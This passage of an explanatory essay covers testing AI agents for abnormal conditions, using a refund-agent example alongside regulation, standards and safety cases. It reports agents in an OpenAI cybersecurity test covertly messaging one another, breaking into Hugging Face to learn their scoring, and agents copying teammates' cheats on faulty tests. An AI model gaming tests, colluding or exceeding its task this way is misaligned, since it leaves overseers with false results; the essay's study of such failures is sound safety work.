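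Little of an agent system could meet this standard. The payment service that refuses a second refund is a running program, so it counts as an active component. A separate refund account would come closer. If the shop puts $500,000 into it each morning and it has no overdraft, the agent can't pay out more than the account holds. The bank's software could still fail, but the limit no longer depends on anything the shop built. The alternative, showing that a failure is extremely unlikely, is mostly unavailable for the model's own behaviour, because trials can't measure such low rates and no theory can establish them instead.

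*Margins* guard against a cliff edge just beyond the planned conditions. When nobody knows how often a natural hazard of a given size occurs, the IAEA recommends adding a margin to the design level instead of tying that level to a frequency. The shop already does this when it tests a ledger that is four minutes behind, twice the worst delay it has seen. Margins work for anything with a scale, such as delay, load or the number of open tickets. A forged approval has no scale, so testers can't add a margin to the worst one they have tested.

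Since Fukushima, the rules have also required designs that let operators connect portable generators and pumps. Staff must be able to get this equipment working before a safety function fails. The shop can make the same comparison. At $3,500 a minute, the agent would take about 140 minutes to reach the daily cap. If a drill shows that a clerk needs three hours to reach someone at the bank who can stop payments, the plan is too slow.

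### A known case at an unknown scale

On 20 December 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost power. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing, according to *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025).

Waymo's list of abnormal cases included dark traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and sometimes ask for confirmation before they proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but requests for confirmation spiked, a backlog built up, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages. Waymo paused the service, told the cars to pull over, and afterwards began giving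 them information about regional outages so that they could cross with less hesitation.

This account comes from the company and doesn't include how many cars stalled or how long they waited. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 20 people each answer one request a minute. At 19 requests a minute, a car seldom waits long. At 30 a minute, the queue grows by ten every minute, and after an hour a new request waits half an hour. Each car could still pass its own test at a dark traffic signal, because one car's requests wouldn't fill the queue.

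The shop has the same weakness, because a hand-over to a clerk counts as a pass in most rows of its table. Its clerks can handle 500 tickets a day and normally get 200. If the refund tool fails for a whole day and the agent correctly hands over all 10,000 requests, the clerks will need about a month to catch up. The shop should therefore add a row for an outage that affects every order. To pass that row, instead of handing over to clerks, the software must hold the orders in a queue, the customers must get a message, and the agent must resume when the tool works again.

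### Agents that were supposed to work alone

Each of the shop's test runs has one copy of the agent handle one order, which assumes that copies work separately. OpenAI made a similar assumption in July 2026, when it ran tens of thousands of agents through a cybersecurity test and meant each to work in isolation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of the agents had discovered a way to leave one another messages through a shared service for installing software. Over five days they posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

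Many of these agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and they aimed to fool the program that scored them. They assigned jobs and kept shared tools. Some ran experiments to help the others, even though doing so was likely to ruin their own runs. About 700 joined the break-in at Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for some hours beforehand soon took part, although they recognised that the break-in was outside their task.

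METR judges that the group reached milestones that a lone agent of similar ability probably would not have reached. A test with a single agent could not have revealed this, since the agent would have had no other agent to write to. Three people conducted the investigation over six days at OpenAI, relying heavily on often unreliable AI agents to read the transcripts. The investigation's scope did not include how the behaviour arose in training.

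A controlled experiment can isolate the effect of teammates on an agent's behavior. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. Agents were instructed not to cheat and to report a problem they could not solve. In most experiments, the agent could read a record of its teammates' submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected.

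| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had judged it (and rejected nearly all) | 34% |

In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheat, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A warning from an honest agent helped much more if it came before the system had accepted the cheat (20% still cheated) than afterwards (82%). Models differed sharply. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time.

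These figures have limits because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and about four fifths of the agents were one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The cheating also did not always last, since none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on a second problem. Other agents were not the only cause either. A single sentence saying that code counts as accepted if it passes the visible tests led 30 of 68 agents working alone to cheat.

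For the shop, the nearest case is a set of notes that all copies of the agent can read. If one copy pays twice and the order shows as settled, the others may treat paying twice as the way to handle a failed refund. The shop should plant such a record in its test system and run the false report again. It should also mark an order as settled only after a program checks it against the ledger, which is close to Vaid's advice to accept work only after hidden tests.

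Testing groups takes many agents because the members of a group influence one another, so each group counts as a single run. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents each. Even if none of 12 groups had failed, the 95% upper bound on the chance that a group fails would be 22%. Lowering that bound to 1% would take 299 groups with no failures, or 29,900 agents in groups of 100.

### Collecting incidents and near misses

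A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. Ezell and colleagues point out that aviation, health care and heavy industry have formal systems for reporting near misses, while public databases of AI incidents rely mostly on voluntary reports and seldom include sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning. They want companies to keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools so that investigators can trace the cause of an incident.

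The shop's best source of new cases is its payment service. Each time the service refuses a second refund, the agent has made a mistake that lost the shop no money. If nobody reads the refusals, an agent could try to pay twice on half of all false reports and the accounts would show no errors. For each refusal, the shop should save the agent's calls, what the ledger showed at that moment, the model version and every message the agent had read.

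The near misses can also show roughly how much the list is missing. Suppose the shop records 40 in three months, and five are of kinds that occurred only once. The chance that the next near miss is of a new kind is then about 5 ÷ 40, or 12.5%. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate. It assumes that the mix of events stays the same, so it is too low when hazards are changing, and it leaves out mistakes that no software detects.

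Adding a row to the table is only part of responding to an incident. The news site The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigations into whether a developer's planned fixes would address the root cause. The shop can check whether its own fixes do so by testing similar cases as well as the one that went wrong.

### Cases the builders have not seen

The maintainers will repair the agent until it passes every case on the list, so after a year a clean result mainly shows that they have fixed those cases. The shop should ask someone else to write roughly ten new cases each quarter and keep them secret until the test. Once the maintainers have seen the results, those cases move to the ordinary list and the next ten replace them.

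If the agent passes all its old cases but fails three of the ten new ones, the old list is too narrow. Passing all ten would be weaker evidence that the list is broad enough. Even if the new cases were a fair sample of what may come, the agent could still fail up to 26% of such cases (the 95% upper confidence bound).

### Releasing in stages

When the shop changes the agent or gives it a new use, it can start with 1% of requests, or 100 a day, and have a clerk check the results. An unlisted hazard that affects 1 request in 1,000 has an even chance of appearing in the first week, or 700 requests. In a week at 10% of requests, it is nearly certain to appear. The false report would appear only about once in ten days at the 1% stage, so staged release can't replace fault injection.

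A small first stage also hides problems of scale. If the agent hands over 6% of its requests, the clerks get six tickets a day during the first stage and hardly notice. At full traffic they would get 600, more than they can handle. The shop should scale every such figure up to full traffic before it moves to the next stage, and run the full load once in the test system.

### Signals that force a review

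ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, emphasises detecting when a system has left the conditions it was designed for and then triggering a safe fallback, as *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* notes. The shop's version needs an immediate measure beside each signal. TEPCO had a review under way in March 2011 but no temporary protection. These entries are invented:

| Signal | At once | In the review |
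|---|---|---|
| The ledger runs more than four minutes behind, the longest delay tested | Hold all repeated refund calls | Test longer delays |
| False reports exceed 1 in 200 requests | Halve the number of refunds the agent may send per minute | Recalculate the loss; look for faults that now coincide |
| Tickets pass 400 a day | Hold new orders in the queue | Test an outage of the same size |
| A near miss fits no row of the table | Send orders of that kind to a clerk | Write a new row and test it |
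| Another program or agent starts writing to orders | Hide its notes from the refund agent | Redo the hazard analysis |
| A more capable AI model goes on sale | Have a clerk check refunds that follow a refusal | Repeat the attack test |
| A similar agent fails at another company | Check whether this agent could do the same | Add the case |

Software can monitor the first three, but a named person has to be responsible for the others, because automated monitoring won't show that a warehouse team has installed a new program.

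### An expiry date on every bound

Some changes trigger no signal, so the bound also needs an expiry date, which the shop can set from its own records. If four unlisted hazards turned up last year, they arrived about once every three months. If they arrive at random, the chance that at least one has appeared since the test is 28% after one month and 63% after three. To keep better than even odds that its list is still complete, the shop has to review it about every two months.

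The review can begin with the new near misses, the changed tools and the current volume of requests, and rerun the fault cases overnight. It doesn't have to repeat every test. The attack test should expire soonest, since it becomes less reliable as soon as a customer has access to a stronger model.

The bound's expiry date is only a reminder unless something enforces it. From the day the bound expires, the shop could have the payment service hold every refund for 24 hours. If the review is still unfinished a week later, the service could refuse the agent's calls. Customers would complain about the delays in the first week, which would give the shop a strong reason to finish the review.

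### Does the list always come too late?

A critic could object that updating cases from incident reports prepares an operator only for accidents that have already happened. An incident has to occur before anyone can report it, and by then someone has lost money or a server. The delay is worse with agents because a new model or tool can create hazards faster than a quarterly review can list them.

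The three accidents give the critic only limited support, because each had a forerunner. TEPCO's trial calculations had produced a flood close to the real one. Smaller outages had already caused Waymo's cars to send confirmation requests, so a log of how many requests each outage produced and how long the cars waited could have shown when the queue would fail. OpenAI has disclosed that its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, two months before the break-in. Cases can therefore be added to the list before harm occurs, provided somebody acts on reports of near misses and calculations about larger events.

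This reply looks stronger in hindsight. Warnings that came to nothing are easy to forget, and before 2011 the trial calculations conflicted with an expert consensus that such an earthquake wasn't credible. A shop that treats every odd log entry as a sign of disaster will soon stop reading its logs. The list usually won't cover a new hazard the first time it occurs, and the loss then depends on limits that work whatever the cause. The daily cap limits the loss from a double payment even if no table describes it. No similar limit contains the damage from a leaked customer address, so the shop should keep addresses out of the agent's reach unless a refund needs them.

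## Meeting laws, standards and outside review

The refund shop has tested its agent because a double payment costs it money. Others may also want the test results, such as a regulator, the bank that sends the refunds, or a company that wants to buy the same agent. What they can demand depends on whether the demand is based on a law, official guidance or a contract.

### The duties in the EU AI Act

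The European Union's AI Act comes closest to making this method compulsory, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. Annex I lists product laws, which extend the high-risk class to AI that serves as a safety component of products such as toys or medical devices.

A refund agent is on neither list. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system cannot be high-risk under Annex III if its intended purpose matches none of the listed uses. If the shop also let the agent decide which customers may buy on credit, the high-risk rules would probably apply. Having a clerk sign off on the decision would not change that. Splitting the decision among three agents would not change it either, because the guidelines treat linked agents that serve a high-risk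 purpose as one system.

*Article 9* requires testing high-risk systems before they go on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit their purpose. These thresholds are similar to acceptance limits set before a test. The provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must also identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and add risks discovered after the sale. The remaining risk from each hazard, and the total remaining risk, must be acceptable.

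The article does not specify a failure threshold or a confidence level. A provider could choose a threshold of 1 failure in 100, run 100 tests without a failure and report success, although that result is consistent with a failure rate of up to 3%. For most Annex III uses, the provider also carries out its own conformity assessment. The article concerns risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a shop's loss of $500 would not count even if the agent were high-risk.

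*Article 15* deals with abnormal conditions directly:

- *Faults.* The system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, both its own and those in its environment. A refund tool's false report would be a fault in the environment. The article suggests backups and fail-safe plans.
- *Learning.* If a system keeps learning in use, its developers must reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs. The simulated agent that learned from customer ratings to hand out refunds had a feedback loop of roughly this kind. A learned habit of retrying payments fits the wording less well, since nothing about it is biased.
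- *Attacks.* The system must resist outsiders who try to alter its behaviour. The article names poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. It does not name prompt injection, though the general duty covers it, and it does not describe how strong an attacker the system has to withstand.

"As resilient as possible" gives a tester no point at which to stop, so the thresholds under Article 9 have to supply one.

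Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved the start date for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the start date for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The stated reasons are that standards and national authorities were not ready in time. A type of system already on the market before its start date can stay there without complying until its design changes significantly. Replacing the underlying model would probably count as such a change, so few agents would keep the exemption for long. The Commission may limit how Articles 9 to 15 apply to some regulated products where product law already gives equal protection.

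The refund agent does have one new duty, which is to disclose that it is AI. According to the law firm Cooley, rules requiring this of chatbots have applied to new systems since 2 August 2026.

### Standards that are still drafts

European standards are meant to spell out these general duties in detail. They are voluntary, but a provider that follows a *harmonised* standard, one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, is legally presumed to comply with the matching article.

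According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one standard by October 2026. That standard covers quality management, and the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) links its presumption of conformity to Article 17, so it does not help a provider show that its fault tests were adequate.

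CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) is the most important draft standard for Article 9. It has chapters on test plans, testing in real conditions and test reports, and an annex with examples of hazards. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". A committee could hardly choose one failure rate for both a hiring tool and a medical device. But without specified levels, two makers of similar hiring tools could choose thresholds, one a hundred times higher than the other, and both follow the standard.

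A draft cybersecurity standard for Article 15 went out for comment on 7 May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*. Work on robustness, the subject closest to fault injection, is further behind. DIN, the German standards body, lists it as a separate project, *AI trustworthiness framework*, Part 5, which began on 4 August 2026.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the final vote on a standard if its comment round goes well. They then leave objections raised in that round for the next version. On 27 November 2026, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the bodies that write these standards more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Openness matters here because the standards will determine in practice how much testing is enough.

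### American guidance

The main American documents on agents come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and following them is voluntary for companies. NIST's AI centre, CAISI, became CAISSI after an executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*).

In October 2026 the centre and two security agencies issued ten practices for companies that train or evaluate highly capable agents (NIST, NSA and CISA, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, 2026). Several match steps the shop has taken. Companies should write down the intended response to "defined scenarios" and have software enforce it, limit each agent's access, run drills, score incidents by severity and bring in outside auditors. They should also expect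 agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* adds that leaders should approve a risk assessment before a run starts or resumes.

The agencies define a *control incident* as significant action by an agent that nobody instructed and that compromises the operator's limits. Their examples include unauthorised payments. An action caused by prompt injection counts as instructed, because an attacker asked for it. A shop that logged only control incidents would therefore record an agent that evaded its payment limits unprompted but leave out the customer with a forged approval. The shop needs to log both, since both lose it money. The agencies' term *near-miss* covers the second refunds that the payment service refuses, at least where the attempt was serious enough.

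Other NIST work is less finished:

- The AI Agent Standards Initiative, begun in early 2026, deals with security controls, identity and how agents work together, according to the law firm Pillsbury.
- Ten design principles for agent identity appeared on 27 October. They separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, and call for logs that the agent can't alter. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that, by NIST's own account, current technology does not yet meet all ten.
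- A draft framework helps organisations build evaluations around their own objectives. Comments closed on 6 October, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).
- A draft vocabulary of attacks and defences, by Hamin (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, would let a buyer and a seller mean the same thing by an attack.

State law goes further but does not cover refunds. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. It counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The developer of the shop's model may have duties under this law, but the shop does not.

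Ordinary law can still make the shop pay for what its agent does. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Such a judgment penalizes a failure financially but doesn't require any particular test beforehand.

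### What a contract can require

For a refund agent, a binding test requirement is most likely to come from a contract. A shop that buys its agent from a vendor can attach its case table and acceptance limits to the contract and require a new test report whenever the vendor changes the model. It can also demand the logs of failed runs, the right to have an outsider repeat the tests, and compensation for duplicate payments. A vendor with 1,000 customers will probably refuse to use a different table for each, so a small shop may have to accept a common one and test its slow ledger itself.

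Contracts can also make voluntary documents binding. For example, carmakers commonly write ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for cars, into their agreements with suppliers. A buyer could do the same with NIST's ten practices, but much of their wording, such as limiting access to "what is necessary", would first have to be made specific enough for a program to check.

### Fields where outsiders name the cases

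Medical electrical equipment has to meet IEC 60601-1, an international standard that requires it to stay safe in any *single fault condition*, meaning that one protection has failed or one abnormal condition is present. The standard lists many such conditions, including a broken earth wire, a blocked fan and a jammed moving part, and sets numerical limits. The alternating current that leaks through a patient may reach 0.1 milliamperes normally and 0.5 milliamperes with one fault. For parts in direct contact with the heart, the limits are ten times lower.

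Considering faults one at a time keeps the list short but leaves out combinations. Designers following the standard partly address this by asking whether anyone would notice the first fault. A hidden fault can go unnoticed for years until a second one occurs, so the design must reveal the first in time or make the second very unlikely. If the duplicate check in the shop's payment service stopped working, for example, nothing would look wrong until the next false report. Sending a deliberate duplicate through the service each morning would reveal the fault.

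Under ISO 26262, the carmaker writes its own test cases. It grades each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often drivers meet the situation and how well they could control it. The standard recommends fault injection, most strongly for the higher grades, but the carmaker and its suppliers choose which faults to inject.

UN Regulation No. 157 (2020) covers systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway without the driver's input. It lists the types of test, such as a stopped vehicle ahead or a car cutting in, but the testing organisation chooses the values for each test, such as speeds and distances. The maker therefore has to build a system that handles each type of event across the whole range of values.

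The US Federal Reserve tests large banks against a hypothetical recession. In the 2025 test, unemployment rose to 10% and house prices fell by a third. The Fed publishes the scenario in February and applies it to each bank's balance sheet from the previous 31 December, so a bank can't rearrange its loans to suit the test. The result determines part of the capital that each bank must hold, so weaker banks must hold more.

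| Field | Who writes the cases | Does the maker know them in advance? | What a fail triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical equipment | An international standards committee | Yes | A redesign, or other proof of safety, before approval |
| Car electronics | The maker and its suppliers | Yes | A repair before release, often under a contract |
| Automated lane keeping | UN members write the types; the tester picks the values | The types only | No approval for sale in countries that apply the rule |
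| Large US banks | The Federal Reserve | Only after the date of the tested balance sheet | More capital; limits on dividends and bonuses if capital falls short |

A standards committee could write single-fault cases for agents fairly soon, because tools fail in a limited number of ways: they give no answer, a false answer or a late answer. Hostile messages would need a rule more like the lane-keeping one, with the types of message published and the wording left to the tester. The bank model would suit an operator with many agents. After a poor result, the operator might have to keep more clerks or lower its daily cap instead of switching off all its agents.

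### Arguing the case to somebody else

A pile of test reports doesn't explain why anyone should trust an agent. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. It begins with one claim and divides it until each part rests on something a reviewer can inspect. The shop's might claim that double payments after false reports cost it at most $50 a day on average, because:

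1. The agent pays twice on at most 1 false report in 100. The evidence is 299 clean runs.
2. No order loses more than $500. The evidence is the payment service's code and the tests of its limit.
3. False reports occur at most ten times a day. The evidence is the shop's log.
4. The agent in use is the version that the shop tested. The evidence is a record of its settings.

Setting the argument out like this lets a reviewer challenge each step. An outsider could repeat the runs and the tests of the limit, but would largely have to trust the log. The reviewer should also ask whether the test ledger was as slow as the real one, a condition that none of the four lines mentions.

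Safety cases can fail badly when their writers already believe the system is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger and was full of errors. Many of those involved had assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe, and the work became a paperwork exercise. The writers left over 40% of the hazards open, and an independent adviser reviewed the case without stopping it.

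A shop whose agent has run for a year without a complaint could make the same mistake. To avoid it, the shop could pay someone to argue that the agent will soon lose a large sum, and require an answer to each point.

### Assessors inside the companies

By late 2026, outside assessors had far more access to the leading AI companies than an ordinary auditor gets from a published safety document. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six staff of METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, would have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

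OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Its four assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each work within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

Anthropic compared its arrangement to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. But examiners have a legal right to be there and regulators can order a bank to change, whereas METR has access because the company agreed to it, and its main way to penalise the company is to publish. The scope of a review matters as much as access. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, for example, did not cover how the agents' behaviour arose in training. METR is also on both companies' lists, so a fault in its methods could affect the assessments of both.

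These assessors examine the companies' models and controls, not a shop's refund tool, and their approval wouldn't be evidence about false reports. But they could measure the model's failure rate while suppressing its signal that someone is testing it, which the shop can't do itself. The shop could then include that rate in its own safety case.

### Published cases and secret ones

If a maker can see the list of test cases, it can train its agent to pass them. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised the official emissions test from the steering wheel's position, the speed, the running time and the air pressure. The cars ran their full emission controls during the test, but on the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides.

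Training an agent on a published test case is sometimes desirable. If a vendor teaches its agent to read the ledger after every reported failure, that reduces the shop's problem, but only if the agent learned to make the check and not just to recognize the exact error message in the test. Training on published hostile messages is less useful because the next attacker won't use the same wording.

Secret cases avoid this. In July, NIST (2026) began a voluntary programme that tests models on blind data in a closed environment, so that the test material is less likely to end up in the models' training. But secrecy also creates problems. Suppose the shop keeps secret its case of contradictory instructions, in which a note on the order conflicts with the refund policy. If nobody has told the vendor which takes priority, its agent may fail for following a reasonable rule, and the vendor can't contest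 a case it has never seen. Rabanser and colleagues used public airline tasks, and outsiders found the errors in them because they could read the tasks. Errors in a secret set could cause good agents to fail for years.

Secret test cases can also leak through use. When a tester runs an agent on a rented model, each case passes through the model provider's computers. The provider may have promised not to train on the cases, but the tester has to rely on that promise.

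The Federal Reserve long withheld parts of its stress-test models, partly because it feared that banks would all adjust their holdings in the same way and become vulnerable to the same shock. Banks objected that they could neither plan for the results nor challenge them, and banking groups sued in December 2024. In October 2025 the Fed proposed opening its models and scenarios to public comment. The Fed's concern about disclosure also applies to agents, because if every vendor trained for the same published list of test cases, their agents could share whatever weakness the list omits.

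The lane-keeping rule and the bank test suggest a workable compromise for the refund agent. The shop publishes its case table, acceptance limits and rules of priority, and the vendor freezes the agent. Once both have done so, an outsider draws the price, the customer's wording, the error text and a ledger delay of up to four minutes for each run. After the test, the vendor sees every case and can dispute the marking, and the outsider writes new cases for the next version. A vendor training for this test would have to cover the whole range of delays and error messages, which would improve the agent.
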